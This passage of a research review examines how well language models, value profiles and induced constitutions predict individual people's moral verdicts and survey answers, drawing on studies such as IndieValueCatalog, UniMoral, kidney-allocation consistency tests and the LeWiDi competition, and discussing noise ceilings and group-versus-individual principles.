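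Finally, a language model may have been trained on the threads. It could then recall how commenters judged a post, or even what the rater wrote about it. This should affect GPT-4o's scores both with strangers' comments and with the rater's own, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. But the rater's comments might help the model recall the right thread, which would inflate the differences too.

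Newer datasets reduce this risk by using recent posts. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses 22,451 dilemmas from the second half of 2024, later than the training data of the GPT model it tests, and keeps the full distribution of verdicts on each one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025. These studies compare models' verdicts with the crowd's or test how stable the models' verdicts are, so they don't measure how well anyone can predict a particular rater. Their posts could be used to test that with a model whose training data predates them, but the training data of models from 2026 may include those threads too.

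## Surveys and dilemma studies with recruited participants

Participants in surveys and experiments answer questions that researchers choose, and they usually answer alone, whereas Reddit commenters choose which quarrels to judge and can read other people's verdicts first. Researchers can also ask the same participant the same question twice. But survey questions are mostly about general attitudes, such as whether divorce is ever justifiable, rather than about what someone did in a particular case.

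### Two hundred answers from the World Values Survey

The largest test uses the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics, trust, ethics and other subjects in over 70 countries. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024), Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues turned 253 of the survey's questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". Their dataset, IndieValueCatalog, contains the answers of about 93,000 people, 800 of whom they set aside for testing. They gave a model up to 200 of a person's statements and had it choose the statements that matched the same person's answers to 39 other questions across 13 topics. They did this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results.

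The test has two versions. In the detailed version, the model has to distinguish "very secure" from "quite secure". In the two-sided version, Jiang and colleagues merged the answers on each side, so most questions have only two options. The language models date from 2024 and are now obsolete, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

| What makes the prediction | Two-sided | Detailed |
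|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o with nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with 200 answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Answer of the most similar person | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with 200 answers, trained on other people | 74.7% | 60.6% |

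On the two-sided version, 200 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine points, but always predicting the most common answer worldwide, which uses no information about the person, was slightly more accurate. On the detailed version, GPT-4o was less accurate with 200 answers than with demographics, and 13 points less accurate than the most common answer.

The 200 answers contained much more information than GPT-4o extracted from them. A simple program that found the people who shared the most answers with the test person and took a majority vote among them was right 73.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got 54.3% right with the same 200 answers before training and 74.7% after it. GPT-4o's direct prediction was therefore a weak baseline, because a value profile could have beaten it and still lost most of the information in the answers.

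However, the better methods all rely on other people's answers to the question they predict, and a new moral case has no answers yet. A prompted model or a constitution can still make a prediction for such a case.

GPT-4o did about as well with demographics as with 50 of the person's own answers, but this understates how useful the answers are, again because GPT-4o used them badly. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama separately on each kind of information, it reached 67.4% with demographics and 73.5% with answers. It beat a baseline of always predicting the most common answer worldwide by about two points with demographics and by more than eight with the person's answers.

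The questions on ethical values and norms, such as whether abortion, divorce or cheating on taxes is ever justifiable, come closest to moral verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 65.5% when it was given no answers to 77.8% when it was given 200. This 12-point gain is larger than the average across topics but much smaller than the gain on religion, where accuracy rose from 37.2% to 72.8%. The answers made no difference on economic questions.

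It's hard to tell how much of the 77.8% reflects knowledge of the individual. Few people anywhere say that taking bribes is justifiable, so always giving the most common answer might score well on this topic too. Jiang and colleagues compare the models with that baseline only across all topics combined. The 200 answers also included others about ethics, so a person's view of abortion probably helped GPT-4o predict their view of divorce. That is a smaller step than predicting a verdict on a family quarrel.

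### Newer models and a harder split

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertIVS*, removed this help from neighbouring questions by withholding a whole topic at a time. They used 480 respondents to the same survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a sociologist specializing in one topic, summarized each person's answers on that topic. Fourteen such summaries, including one about demographics, make up a profile much like a value profile. The model then predicted the person's answers on the withheld topic from the other topics. The profiles reached 57.4%, 5.3 points higher than statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog.

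Here a summary predicted better than the answers it was based on, whereas Sorensen and colleagues found the opposite on all their large datasets. The harder split may explain the difference. With every answer about ethics missing, the model has to infer a person's view of divorce from what they said about religion, family and politics, and the summaries already contain some of these inferences. When closely related answers are available, as they were for Jiang and colleagues, a summary may only lose detail. Another possible explanation is that nobody had trained Gemini to use the list of statements. The results with GPT-4o and Llama show how much an untrained model can miss in such a list.

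The 57.4% is not comparable with the scores in the table above, because Wang and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same range of the scale as the real answer. They also report that the model gave the right answer 90.8% of the time when the profile covered all topics, but in that case it was reproducing known answers rather than predicting unseen ones. Writing the profile and reading it back therefore loses about one answer in eleven.

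Current models seem to be much better at direct prediction than GPT-4o was. In the General Social Survey test by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 used a person's other survey answers to predict the target answers with 69.3% accuracy, ten points better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers also trained decision trees on other participants' answers to the target questions. Using each person's demographics and other survey answers, the trees reached 72.6%, about three points above Claude. In IndieValueCatalog, copying similar people's answers beat GPT-4o by ten points. The two surveys differ too much for an exact comparison, but a constitution tested today would have to compete with much more accurate direct predictions than in 2024.

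### Choices in moral dilemmas

Unlike these questions, the dilemmas in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) describe particular situations. Kumar and Jurgens had a language model write variations on 16 dilemmas from psychology and turn 200 Reddit posts into dilemmas. Their dataset, UniMoral, contains 488 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish said which action they would choose. They also completed one questionnaire about moral values and another about cultural values, and wrote a short description of themselves.

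Three small models then predicted the choices. For each prediction, they received the dilemma and either the person's answers to a questionnaire, their self-description or their choices in other dilemmas. The moral questionnaire led to the best predictions, closely followed by the self-descriptions, but even these predictions were not significantly better than chance.

This result is weaker evidence against principles than it seems. A moral questionnaire does record which general values a person endorses, but the models had at most eight billion parameters and no training on the task, and the averages include languages such as Hindi and Arabic, in which they did poorly. If most people preferred the same action in most dilemmas, a model could beat chance by guessing the popular choice, without any information about the individual. The models didn't beat chance, so either they couldn't guess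 the popular choice or people were nearly evenly divided. Three people judged each dilemma in each language, so checking how well two people's choices predict the third person's could show which explanation is right.

The participants also said what they would do, which can differ from what they think is right. Someone may admit that she would keep a wallet she found, even though she believes she should take it to the police.

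Kumar and Jurgens also tested whether the models could name the principle behind a choice. Some participants had rated how well their choice fitted each of four ethical ideas: following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character. Given a participant's choice, the models had to pick the idea that person had rated highest. They did significantly better than chance only when they were also given the person's ratings from another dilemma. A model that writes principles from verdicts alone has no such ratings, so its explanations may often differ from those people would give.

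### Asking people for their principles

Researchers can ask people for their principles directly instead of inferring them from verdicts. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 121 participants five minutes to explain when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread. One group wrote a paragraph. The others answered questions from GPT-4, which asked for verdicts on specific cases, yes-or-no answers to more general questions, or longer answers. Everyone then judged a set of new situations, and GPT-4 predicted each person's verdicts from what that person had written.

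The answers often contained exceptions. One participant approved of stealing bread for a starving child but not of breaking into a closed store when the person could afford to pay, because that would damage the store. Another saw no problem with stealing to feed a family but objected to stealing to get back at the company that makes the bread. ICAI+ tries to recover such exceptions by rewriting principles that fail on some cases. People who state their exceptions directly may also provide information that no collection of past verdicts contains.

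GPT-4 predicted the moral verdicts significantly better with answers to any of the three kinds of questions than with no information about the person. Li and colleagues ran the same experiment on which articles people want to read and which strings look like email addresses. GPT-4 predicted better from yes-or-no questions than from paragraphs in all three experiments, but with about 30 people per group, the difference for moral verdicts was not statistically significant.

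People can also misdescribe their own judgments. In the email experiment, predictions were slightly less accurate with participants' paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Similarly, somebody who writes "Stealing is always wrong" could excuse a hungry child for stealing a few minutes later. ICAI would discard a principle that failed to predict many of the person's verdicts, but a model that receives only the paragraph has no verdicts to test the principle against.

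Park and colleagues also had their participants write a short paragraph about themselves. Given these paragraphs, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 59.7% of the survey answers, which was no better than with demographics and about as good as guessing the most common answer. However, the participants wrote about their background and personality, and nobody asked them to state principles.

### Interviews, summaries and digital twins

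Two hours of interviewing produced transcripts of about 6,500 words per person, and raised accuracy to 69.4%. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues had a model condense each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's way of speaking. Accuracy fell only to 68.7%. Measured from the 60.4% for demographics, the bullet points kept

(68.7 − 60.4) / (69.4 − 60.4) = 8.3 / 9.0 = 92%

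of the interview's benefit. Randomly deleting 80% of each transcript left an accuracy of 67.1%, or 74% of the benefit, so much of an interview is redundant for this purpose.

The result is encouraging for summaries in general, but these summaries are not lists of principles. The interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, and answers to about four in ten can be inferred. For instance, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. Bullet points preserve such facts well. But a new moral judgment rarely follows from a fact about the person's life, so to predict one, a summary would have to preserve how the person weighs one consideration against another.

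The interviews did not help predict how participants behaved in five economic games, in which they could share money with another player, trust that player or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement. One reason the interviews didn't help is that the model overestimated how much people would maximize their earnings. Descriptions of someone's values may therefore predict their opinions better than their conduct, even in matters of fairness.

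Articles about the first version of this study often mention an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this figure is relative to how often participants gave the same answers when retested. The corresponding figure for simulations based on demographics was about 70%. In the revised study, simulations based on interviews were 69.4% accurate, which is 87% of the participants' own retest agreement of 79.5%. By the same measure, always giving the most common answer would score 75%, and simulations based on demographics score 76%. A normalized score in the eighties can therefore include only a fairly modest gain from information about the individual.

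Researchers who study digital twins have tested this individual part separately. Peng, Brucks and colleagues reported in "Digital Twins Are Funhouse Mirrors" (2026) that simulations of people agreed more with a generic simulation than with the people themselves. Park and colleagues repeated the test on 200 of their participants. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a model that had no information about the person 75% of the time, and with the person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with that model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. This test would also suit constitutions, because one that only described common moral opinion would fail it even if its accuracy were high.

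Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so it would be useful for others to repeat the revised analysis.

### How often people repeat their moral verdicts

The 79.5% retest figure is for survey questions, many with more than two options. The best measurements for moral verdicts on specific cases come from Boerstler and colleagues, who asked people to choose repeatedly between patients who needed a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed answers that 52 people gave over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features varied.

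On three of the six pairs, over 99% of all answers favoured the same patient, and participants gave their own more common answer at least 99% of the time on average. The other three pairs were controversial, and participants gave their more common answer 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% of the time on average. Participants varied widely, from those who never changed their answer to those who chose each patient half the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

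These percentages can serve directly as noise ceilings, and they average 86.7% for the controversial pairs. The true ceiling is probably a little lower, since even if a person chose all 20 answers by tossing a coin, their more common answer would make up about 59% of them on average, rather than 50%.

People changed their answers mostly when the choice between two patients was close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as waiting time and years of life gained, then used those weights to score both patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable the further apart the two scores were, with a correlation of 0.43. A person's less common answer to a pair also took longer on average, so haste is unlikely to explain the changes. A good model of a person could recognize close choices and give each answer a probability near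 50%.

Figures for other dilemmas are similar. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), as described by Boerstler and colleagues, found that 8% to 20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, changed sides when asked again whether to sacrifice some people to save others, so retest agreement was 80% to 92%. Under the bounds given at the start for verdicts with two options, the ceiling is between 80% and 89% for the least stable of these dilemmas and between 92% and 96% for the most stable.

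With these ceilings, one can reconsider GPT-4o's 77.8% on the ethical questions of the World Values Survey. If people were as inconsistent on all of those questions as on the controversial kidney choices, the ceiling would be 86.7%, and GPT-4o would have reached 90% of it. A more informative calculation starts from the 65.5% that GPT-4o scored with no information about the person. The 200 answers then provided

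(77.8 − 65.5) / (86.7 − 65.5) = 12.3 / 21.2 = 58%

of the possible improvement. If half of the questions were as easy as the uncontroversial kidney choices, the ceiling would be 93% and the share would fall to 45%. Depending on which assumption is closer, between about a third and three fifths of GPT-4o's errors would be unavoidable. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies the consistency of 52 people choosing between patients to survey respondents who answered each question once.

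By the same reasoning, inconsistency probably isn't the main reason for the low scores on controversial Reddit conflicts. The best method there had a macro F1 of about 61, and a ceiling near 87% would leave most of the shortfall unexplained.

Some changes in a person's answers reflect a change of view rather than noise. A person might come to care more about waiting time during the second week and judge consistently from then on. Recent verdicts could then predict new ones well, even though older verdicts would predict them badly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) can separate change from noise because it presents the same six kidney choices twice in every session. Answers that differ within a session are probably noise, while answers that match within each session but differ between sessions probably reflect a changed view. A single accuracy ceiling calculated from all the answers would not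 distinguish the two cases.

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of questions needed by choosing each one based on what earlier answers leave uncertain. In simulations, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that this helped in some settings with little noise but could backfire when the simulated person's preferences changed a lot. Its success also depended on assuming the right kind of decision process. A weighted sum of features may poorly describe a person who checks one feature after another, as in a small decision tree.

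Even a perfectly consistent person would be hard to describe from a single session. Boerstler and colleagues trained separate models on each session's choices and compared their predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the type of model, while models of different people agreed on 73% to 78%. The researchers then replaced the participants' answers with those of a fixed rule, such as always preferring the patient who has waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models trained on the rule's answers still agreed on only 89% of the pairs. More than half of the disagreement between two models of the same person could therefore come from having too few choices to learn from. If a language model wrote different constitutions from verdicts that someone gave a week apart,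 the difference alone would be weak evidence that the person had changed.

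## Principles for a group and principles for a person when people disagree

When one person has given too few verdicts to learn from, researchers can pool many people's verdicts and write one constitution for the group. But that constitution makes the same prediction for every member, so it will be wrong about someone whenever members disagree.

### What overall accuracy hides

Suppose 75% of a woman's verdicts match the majority verdict on the same case, and the other 25% are dissenting verdicts. A group constitution that predicts the majority verdict perfectly is right about her 75% of the time, but it gets every dissenting verdict wrong. Now suppose her own value profile leads to correct predictions for 90% of the verdicts that match the majority and 30% of the dissenting ones. Its overall accuracy is

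0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.675 + 0.075 = 75%

The two methods tie, although only the profile contains anything about how she differs from other people.

With two possible verdicts, the profile predicts dissent correctly in 7.5% of all cases and wrongly in another 7.5%. Each correct prediction of dissent gives the profile one more correct verdict than the group constitution, and each wrong one gives it one fewer. Predicting dissent therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of those predictions are correct. Exactly half are correct here, so the profile is no more accurate than the constitution, even though its predictions of dissent are correct twice as often as they would be if it picked cases at random.

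Log loss can show whether a profile helps predict dissent. A model that always gives dissent a probability of 25% has a loss of 0.56. If it instead uses 50% where the profile predicts dissent and about 21% elsewhere, the loss falls to 0.54. Few readers would know what such a small drop means, so it is clearer to report accuracy separately for dissenting verdicts and for the other verdicts. Both figures are necessary, because a program that always predicts the opposite of the majority gets every dissenting verdict right.

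The majority must also exclude the rater's own verdict. If three people judge each case by tossing coins, each of them will match the majority 75% of the time, but only because their own verdict counts towards it. Many datasets have about five or fewer raters per case, so including the rater's own verdict can make people look much more conformist than they are.

Dissenting verdicts have a lower noise ceiling, too. Suppose the woman has a stable verdict on every case and gives it 90% of the time. For a quarter of her recorded verdicts to be dissenting, her stable verdict must match the majority in about 81% of cases:

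0.81 × 0.10 + 0.19 × 0.90 ≈ 0.25

The product 0.81 × 0.10 is the share of cases where she really agrees with the majority but slips, and these slips make up about a third of her recorded dissents. A model that knew all her stable verdicts would be right 90% of the time overall, but on only about 68% of the dissenting verdicts. The profile's 30% should therefore be compared with 68%, not 100%.

These percentages are invented because the main studies of induced principles don't report the real ones. The experiments with ICAI, ICAI+ and value profiles don't measure how accurately they predict people's moral verdicts when those differ from the majority's. SOLAR's scores on controversial conflicts come closest, but they combine dissenting verdicts with ones that match the majority's, and SOLAR uses principles only to find relevant comments.

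### Groups formed from value profiles

Researchers can group people by how they judge instead of by who they are. Sorensen and colleagues did this by assigning each rater the best-fitting of two, four or eight shared value profiles. Their algorithm chooses these profiles from 100 candidates by replacing one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the total loss most, and it normally stops when no replacement lowers the loss further. They then trained a new model to apply the shared profiles and tested it on new raters.

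This method could put two people in the same group even if they judged entirely different quarrels, because the applying model can estimate how someone with a given profile would rate any item. Other ways of grouping people by their answers usually require them to have answered the same questions.

The table shows how much of the usable information in a rater's own examples each method preserved. The demographic row uses the single most informative variable for each topic, which was country for toxicity, ideology for political opinions and the importance of religion for hate speech.

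| What the model knows about the rater | Toxicity | Political opinions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best demographic variable | 2% | 58% | 13% |
| One of two shared profiles | 60% | 56% | −5% |
| One of four shared profiles | 88% | 69% | 37% |
| One of eight shared profiles | 93% | 77% | 46% |
| The rater's own profile | 71% | 74% | 76% |

For two profiles on political opinions, Sorensen and colleagues give 51% in their text but 56% in their results table, and the losses they report support the 56% figure.

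Eight shared profiles did about as well as individual ones on political opinions and better on toxicity. On hate speech, two shared profiles did slightly worse than having no information about the rater, and even eight preserved much less than individual profiles. On ValuePrism, eight shared profiles preserved only 23%, compared with 94% for individual ones.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that raters fall into a few groups on some subjects, but that disagreement on others has too many sources for such a grouping. They acknowledge that their algorithm may also have failed to find the best groups.

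Grouping may also have worked better on some datasets because they have more labels per item. It worked well on political opinions and toxicity, where many raters judged each item and the applying model could learn how each group judged it. It worked badly on hate speech (about two labels per item) and ValuePrism (about six). If this is the reason, shared profiles would help less with new moral cases, which nobody in the group has judged yet. Researchers could check this by testing the groups on items that the applying model never saw in training.

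A shared profile can predict a rater's judgments better than a profile written about that rater, probably because the algorithm picks the shared profile based on how well it predicts the rater's past ratings. For toxicity, choosing between a strict and a lenient profile also captures how readily the rater calls something toxic, which individual profiles may leave out.

The two shared profiles for toxicity support this explanation. One includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior", and the other "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". But both include the belief that intentions matter more than impact. A similar split of moral raters would separate harsh judges from lenient ones without showing what either group values. With four groups, the profiles become a little more specific, and one adds that playful banter isn't necessarily toxic.

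### When demographic groups help

On political opinions, grouping people by ideology preserved about as much information as two shared profiles did. The two methods also produced nearly the same groups. Almost everyone in one profile group was conservative and most people in the other were liberal, even though the model that inferred the profiles was given no demographic facts. For toxicity, however, the four groups mixed people of different ages, sexes, races, education levels and countries.

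Sorensen and colleagues conclude that their groups explain more than the best demographic groupings. This is true for single demographic variables that divide people into a similar number of groups. But all 11 demographic variables together preserved 81% of the information on political opinions, slightly more than eight shared profiles did.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning language models with people's gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve predictions of how individuals perceive a text, but fine-tuning with individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin. This doesn't conflict with the result for political opinions, because the four variables didn't include ideology.

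How much demographics help predict moral verdicts probably depends on the question. Ideology may well help predict verdicts on abortion, but there is less reason to expect it to predict whether someone excuses a man for skipping a friend's wedding.

### Constitutions for two groups and two users

Findeis and colleagues used ICAI to explain differences between regional groups in PRISM. The PRISM researchers had found that participants born in one region (Group A) ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than other participants did, and that those born in another region (Group B) ranked Llama-2-7b lower. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which a Group A participant preferred Mistral's reply to another model's, and 80 pairs in which a Group B participant rejected Llama's reply.

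The table shows the share of choices GPT-4o matched, averaged over six runs. It includes the two Chatbot Arena users described at the start, whom Findeis and colleagues picked because their preferences differed.

| Whose choices | No constitution | Their own constitution | The other group's or user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 30 pairs | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B, 80 pairs | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |
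| User with 12 choices | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User with 9 choices | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |

Each constitution best predicted the choices of the people it came from. Group A's constitutions favoured concise replies, while Group B's varied more and often favoured detailed descriptions. This may be why Group A's constitutions predicted Group B's choices worse than chance.

The gains for the two users are small in absolute terms. Without a constitution, GPT-4o already matched 10 of one user's 12 choices and 8 of the other's 9. With the personal constitutions, it matched about one more choice for one user and about half a choice more for the other.

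ICAI selected the principles for matching the same choices they were scored on, so the scores for the group and the two users don't measure prediction. Findeis and colleagues wanted to explain the recorded choices rather than predict new ones, so the constitutions describe only 30, 80, 12 and 9 past choices.

The group constitutions have another problem, which a held-out test on similar pairs wouldn't fix. Mistral's reply won in all 30 of Group A's pairs, so a principle that only described Mistral's style would match every choice. If Mistral's replies were usually shorter than other models', ICAI would find a preference for concise replies even if Group A cared about something else. It would help to run ICAI on pairs in which people from other regions chose Mistral, since getting the same principles would mean that they describe Mistral's replies rather than Group A's preferences.

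Researchers could easily make the same mistake with moral verdicts. Suppose they collect only cases in which members of a group excused a lie. The resulting constitution would describe excusable lies, but it couldn't show how the group's standards differ from anyone else's, because the data would leave out the lies that members condemned.

Testing the same principles on everyone's choices avoids this problem. Findeis and colleagues did this when they searched for biases in chat data. One principle favored the reply that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". Where it applied, it matched 58% of choices in PRISM (about 3,460 pairs) but only 41% in Chatbot Arena (about 520 pairs), a gap too large for chance to explain. But PRISM has more conversations about controversial topics, where people may want neutrality more, so the gap doesn't show that the two groups have different values.

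In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues did hold out choices, using two datasets from Anthropic. In one, people picked the more helpful of two replies, and in the other, the less harmful. GPT-4o-mini wrote constitutions from 100 choices of each kind and predicted 1,000 new ones. It predicted better with the matching constitution than with none, and constitutions written for one kind of choice did poorly on the other. Principles can therefore predict new choices by a group with a distinct standard. But these groups had been told what to look for, so they probably differed more consistently than groups whose members judge freely.

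### Predicting each rater's judgment

Researchers were predicting individual dissent before language models wrote principles. In "Jury Learning" (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model, without written principles, to predict how each person in a dataset would label an online comment. The user decides whose judgment counts by choosing which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions, and the jury's predicted labels determine the result. For example, a moderator could give more seats to people who are often targets of harassment. When practitioners composed juries, the results differed from the standard classifier's in 14% of cases.

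*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test, the Learning With Disagreements competition (LeWiDi). Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. In one of the two tasks, which the organizers call perspectivist, teams had to predict the label each person gave. The labels concerned whether a reply is ironic, how sarcastic a remark is, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. These are not moral judgments, but predicting them poses the same statistical problem.

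*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the competition's overall winner, which predicts directly from a person's past labels. Sorensen and Choi trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on more than 40 datasets with varied answers and then on each competition dataset. To predict a label, they fill the prompt with as many of the person's earlier labels as fit, about 16 for irony and 29 for sarcasm. They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In the table, the error for sarcasm is the average distance from the person's rating, as a share of the scale.

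| Predictor | Irony, labels wrong | Sarcasm, average error |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label for everyone | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Full system | 28.9% | 15.6% |
| Without demographics | 29.5% | 15.6% |
| With one past label instead of many | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Without training on the competition dataset | 31.6% | 19.1% |
| Without any of this extra training | 33.6% | 19.2% |

The rater's own labels mattered much more than demographics, which made no difference for sarcasm and very little for irony. The labels mattered even for the pairs of questions, where the system could have learned about each rater in training, since only four people labelled the pairs and the prompt stated which of them to predict. Cutting the rater's labelled examples to one raised the average error from 12% of the scale to 22%.

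The simple baseline of giving everyone the most common label was hardest to beat on the irony dataset. The winning team's error was only 2.7 points lower than the baseline's, and no other team beat the baseline significantly. Without extra training, Gemma did worse than the baseline even with 16 of the person's labels in the prompt. GPT-4o had the same difficulty with 200 answers from the World Values Survey.

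The choice of examples can also matter. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, took second place by giving language models ten of each person's past labels. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, choosing examples that covered the person's different labels gave more consistent results than choosing them at random or by similarity. This resembles the benefit of contrasting verdicts for lopsided raters in SOLAR.

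Another team fine-tuned a smaller model for each pair of text and rater, and it won on the two datasets with only four raters. Raters in those datasets had also explained their labels, and the best systems used these explanations. An explanation of the label being predicted would nearly reveal it, as a Reddit comment does with its verdict, so the irony and sarcasm results are a more reliable guide to how well the systems predict labels.

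The competition doesn't show how well any system predicts the labels that differ from the majority's. Its scores average over all labels, and its baseline gives every item in the dataset the same label instead of using the majority's label for each item. A system could beat that baseline just by identifying the replies that nearly everyone finds ironic. Adding more of a person's past labels raises the irony score by 1.6 points, which is better evidence of learning about the person, but even this gain may mostly reflect how often the person answers "ironic". The organizers have published the test labels, so each team could still calculate its accuracy on those that differ from the majority's.

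All the people in the test data also appeared in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. The winning method could be applied to new people by putting their labels in the prompt, but the competition didn't test this.

### Choosing between a group and a person

The main argument for extracting principles from a group is that a group provides more data. Under the description-length bound, forty verdicts from one person are too few to guarantee anything about the error of three written principles. Fifty people with forty verdicts each provide 2,000 verdicts, enough to keep the true error within 0.23 of the training error. The actual benefit is smaller, since verdicts by the same person or on the same case aren't independent. More data also can't remove disagreement within the group. If a quarter of the verdicts differ from the group's majority, even a constitution that always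 predicts the majority verdict is wrong a quarter of the time.

Groups can also protect privacy. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people may not want their values inferred and written down, and a profile shared with hundreds of others reveals less than a personal one. However, assigning a person to a group still requires collecting their ratings, and the group itself can be revealing. On political opinions, belonging to one of the two profile groups was almost the same as being conservative.

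The main objection to group constitutions is stereotyping. If 70% of a group would find it acceptable for the father to refuse to pay for his daughter's wedding, a group constitution predicts that view for the other 30% as well. Predicting a 70% probability for each member would reflect the disagreement more accurately, but it wouldn't show who disagrees. Findeis and colleagues add that several constitutions may fit a group's choices equally well, so someone could pick the one that makes the group look worst. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation with every constitution it generates.

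An algorithm that chooses groups by total loss also tends to leave out small minorities. Suppose one candidate profile would lower the loss by 0.30 for 3% of raters, and another would lower it by 0.05 for 40%. The first would reduce the average loss by 0.009 and the second by 0.02, so the algorithm would choose the second. The 3% would keep a profile that fits them badly, even though each of them had much more to gain. Sorensen and colleagues suggest measuring how well the best available profile fits each rater. A poor fit could identify people whose views no group represents, but it could also identify people who answered at random.

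Individual profiles avoid these problems. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by values they would endorse on reflection than by a group they never chose to belong to. But a profile extracted from verdicts is a guess about someone's values, and a wrong guess misrepresents that person as much as a stereotype would.

One can combine the two approaches by starting with a group constitution and adding principles only where a person disagrees with it. The group's data would determine the common principles, so the person's own verdicts would be needed only for the exceptions. For a rater who accepts most of the group's principles, the addition might be a single sentence, such as "Adult children must obey their parents."

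But finding even one exception may require many verdicts. If the woman who dissents a quarter of the time judges forty cases, she gives about ten dissenting verdicts, and about three of those are slips. The inducing model would have to infer her exceptions from the other seven without knowing which seven they are. She would have to judge almost 300 cases to provide fifty dissents that reflect her stable views.
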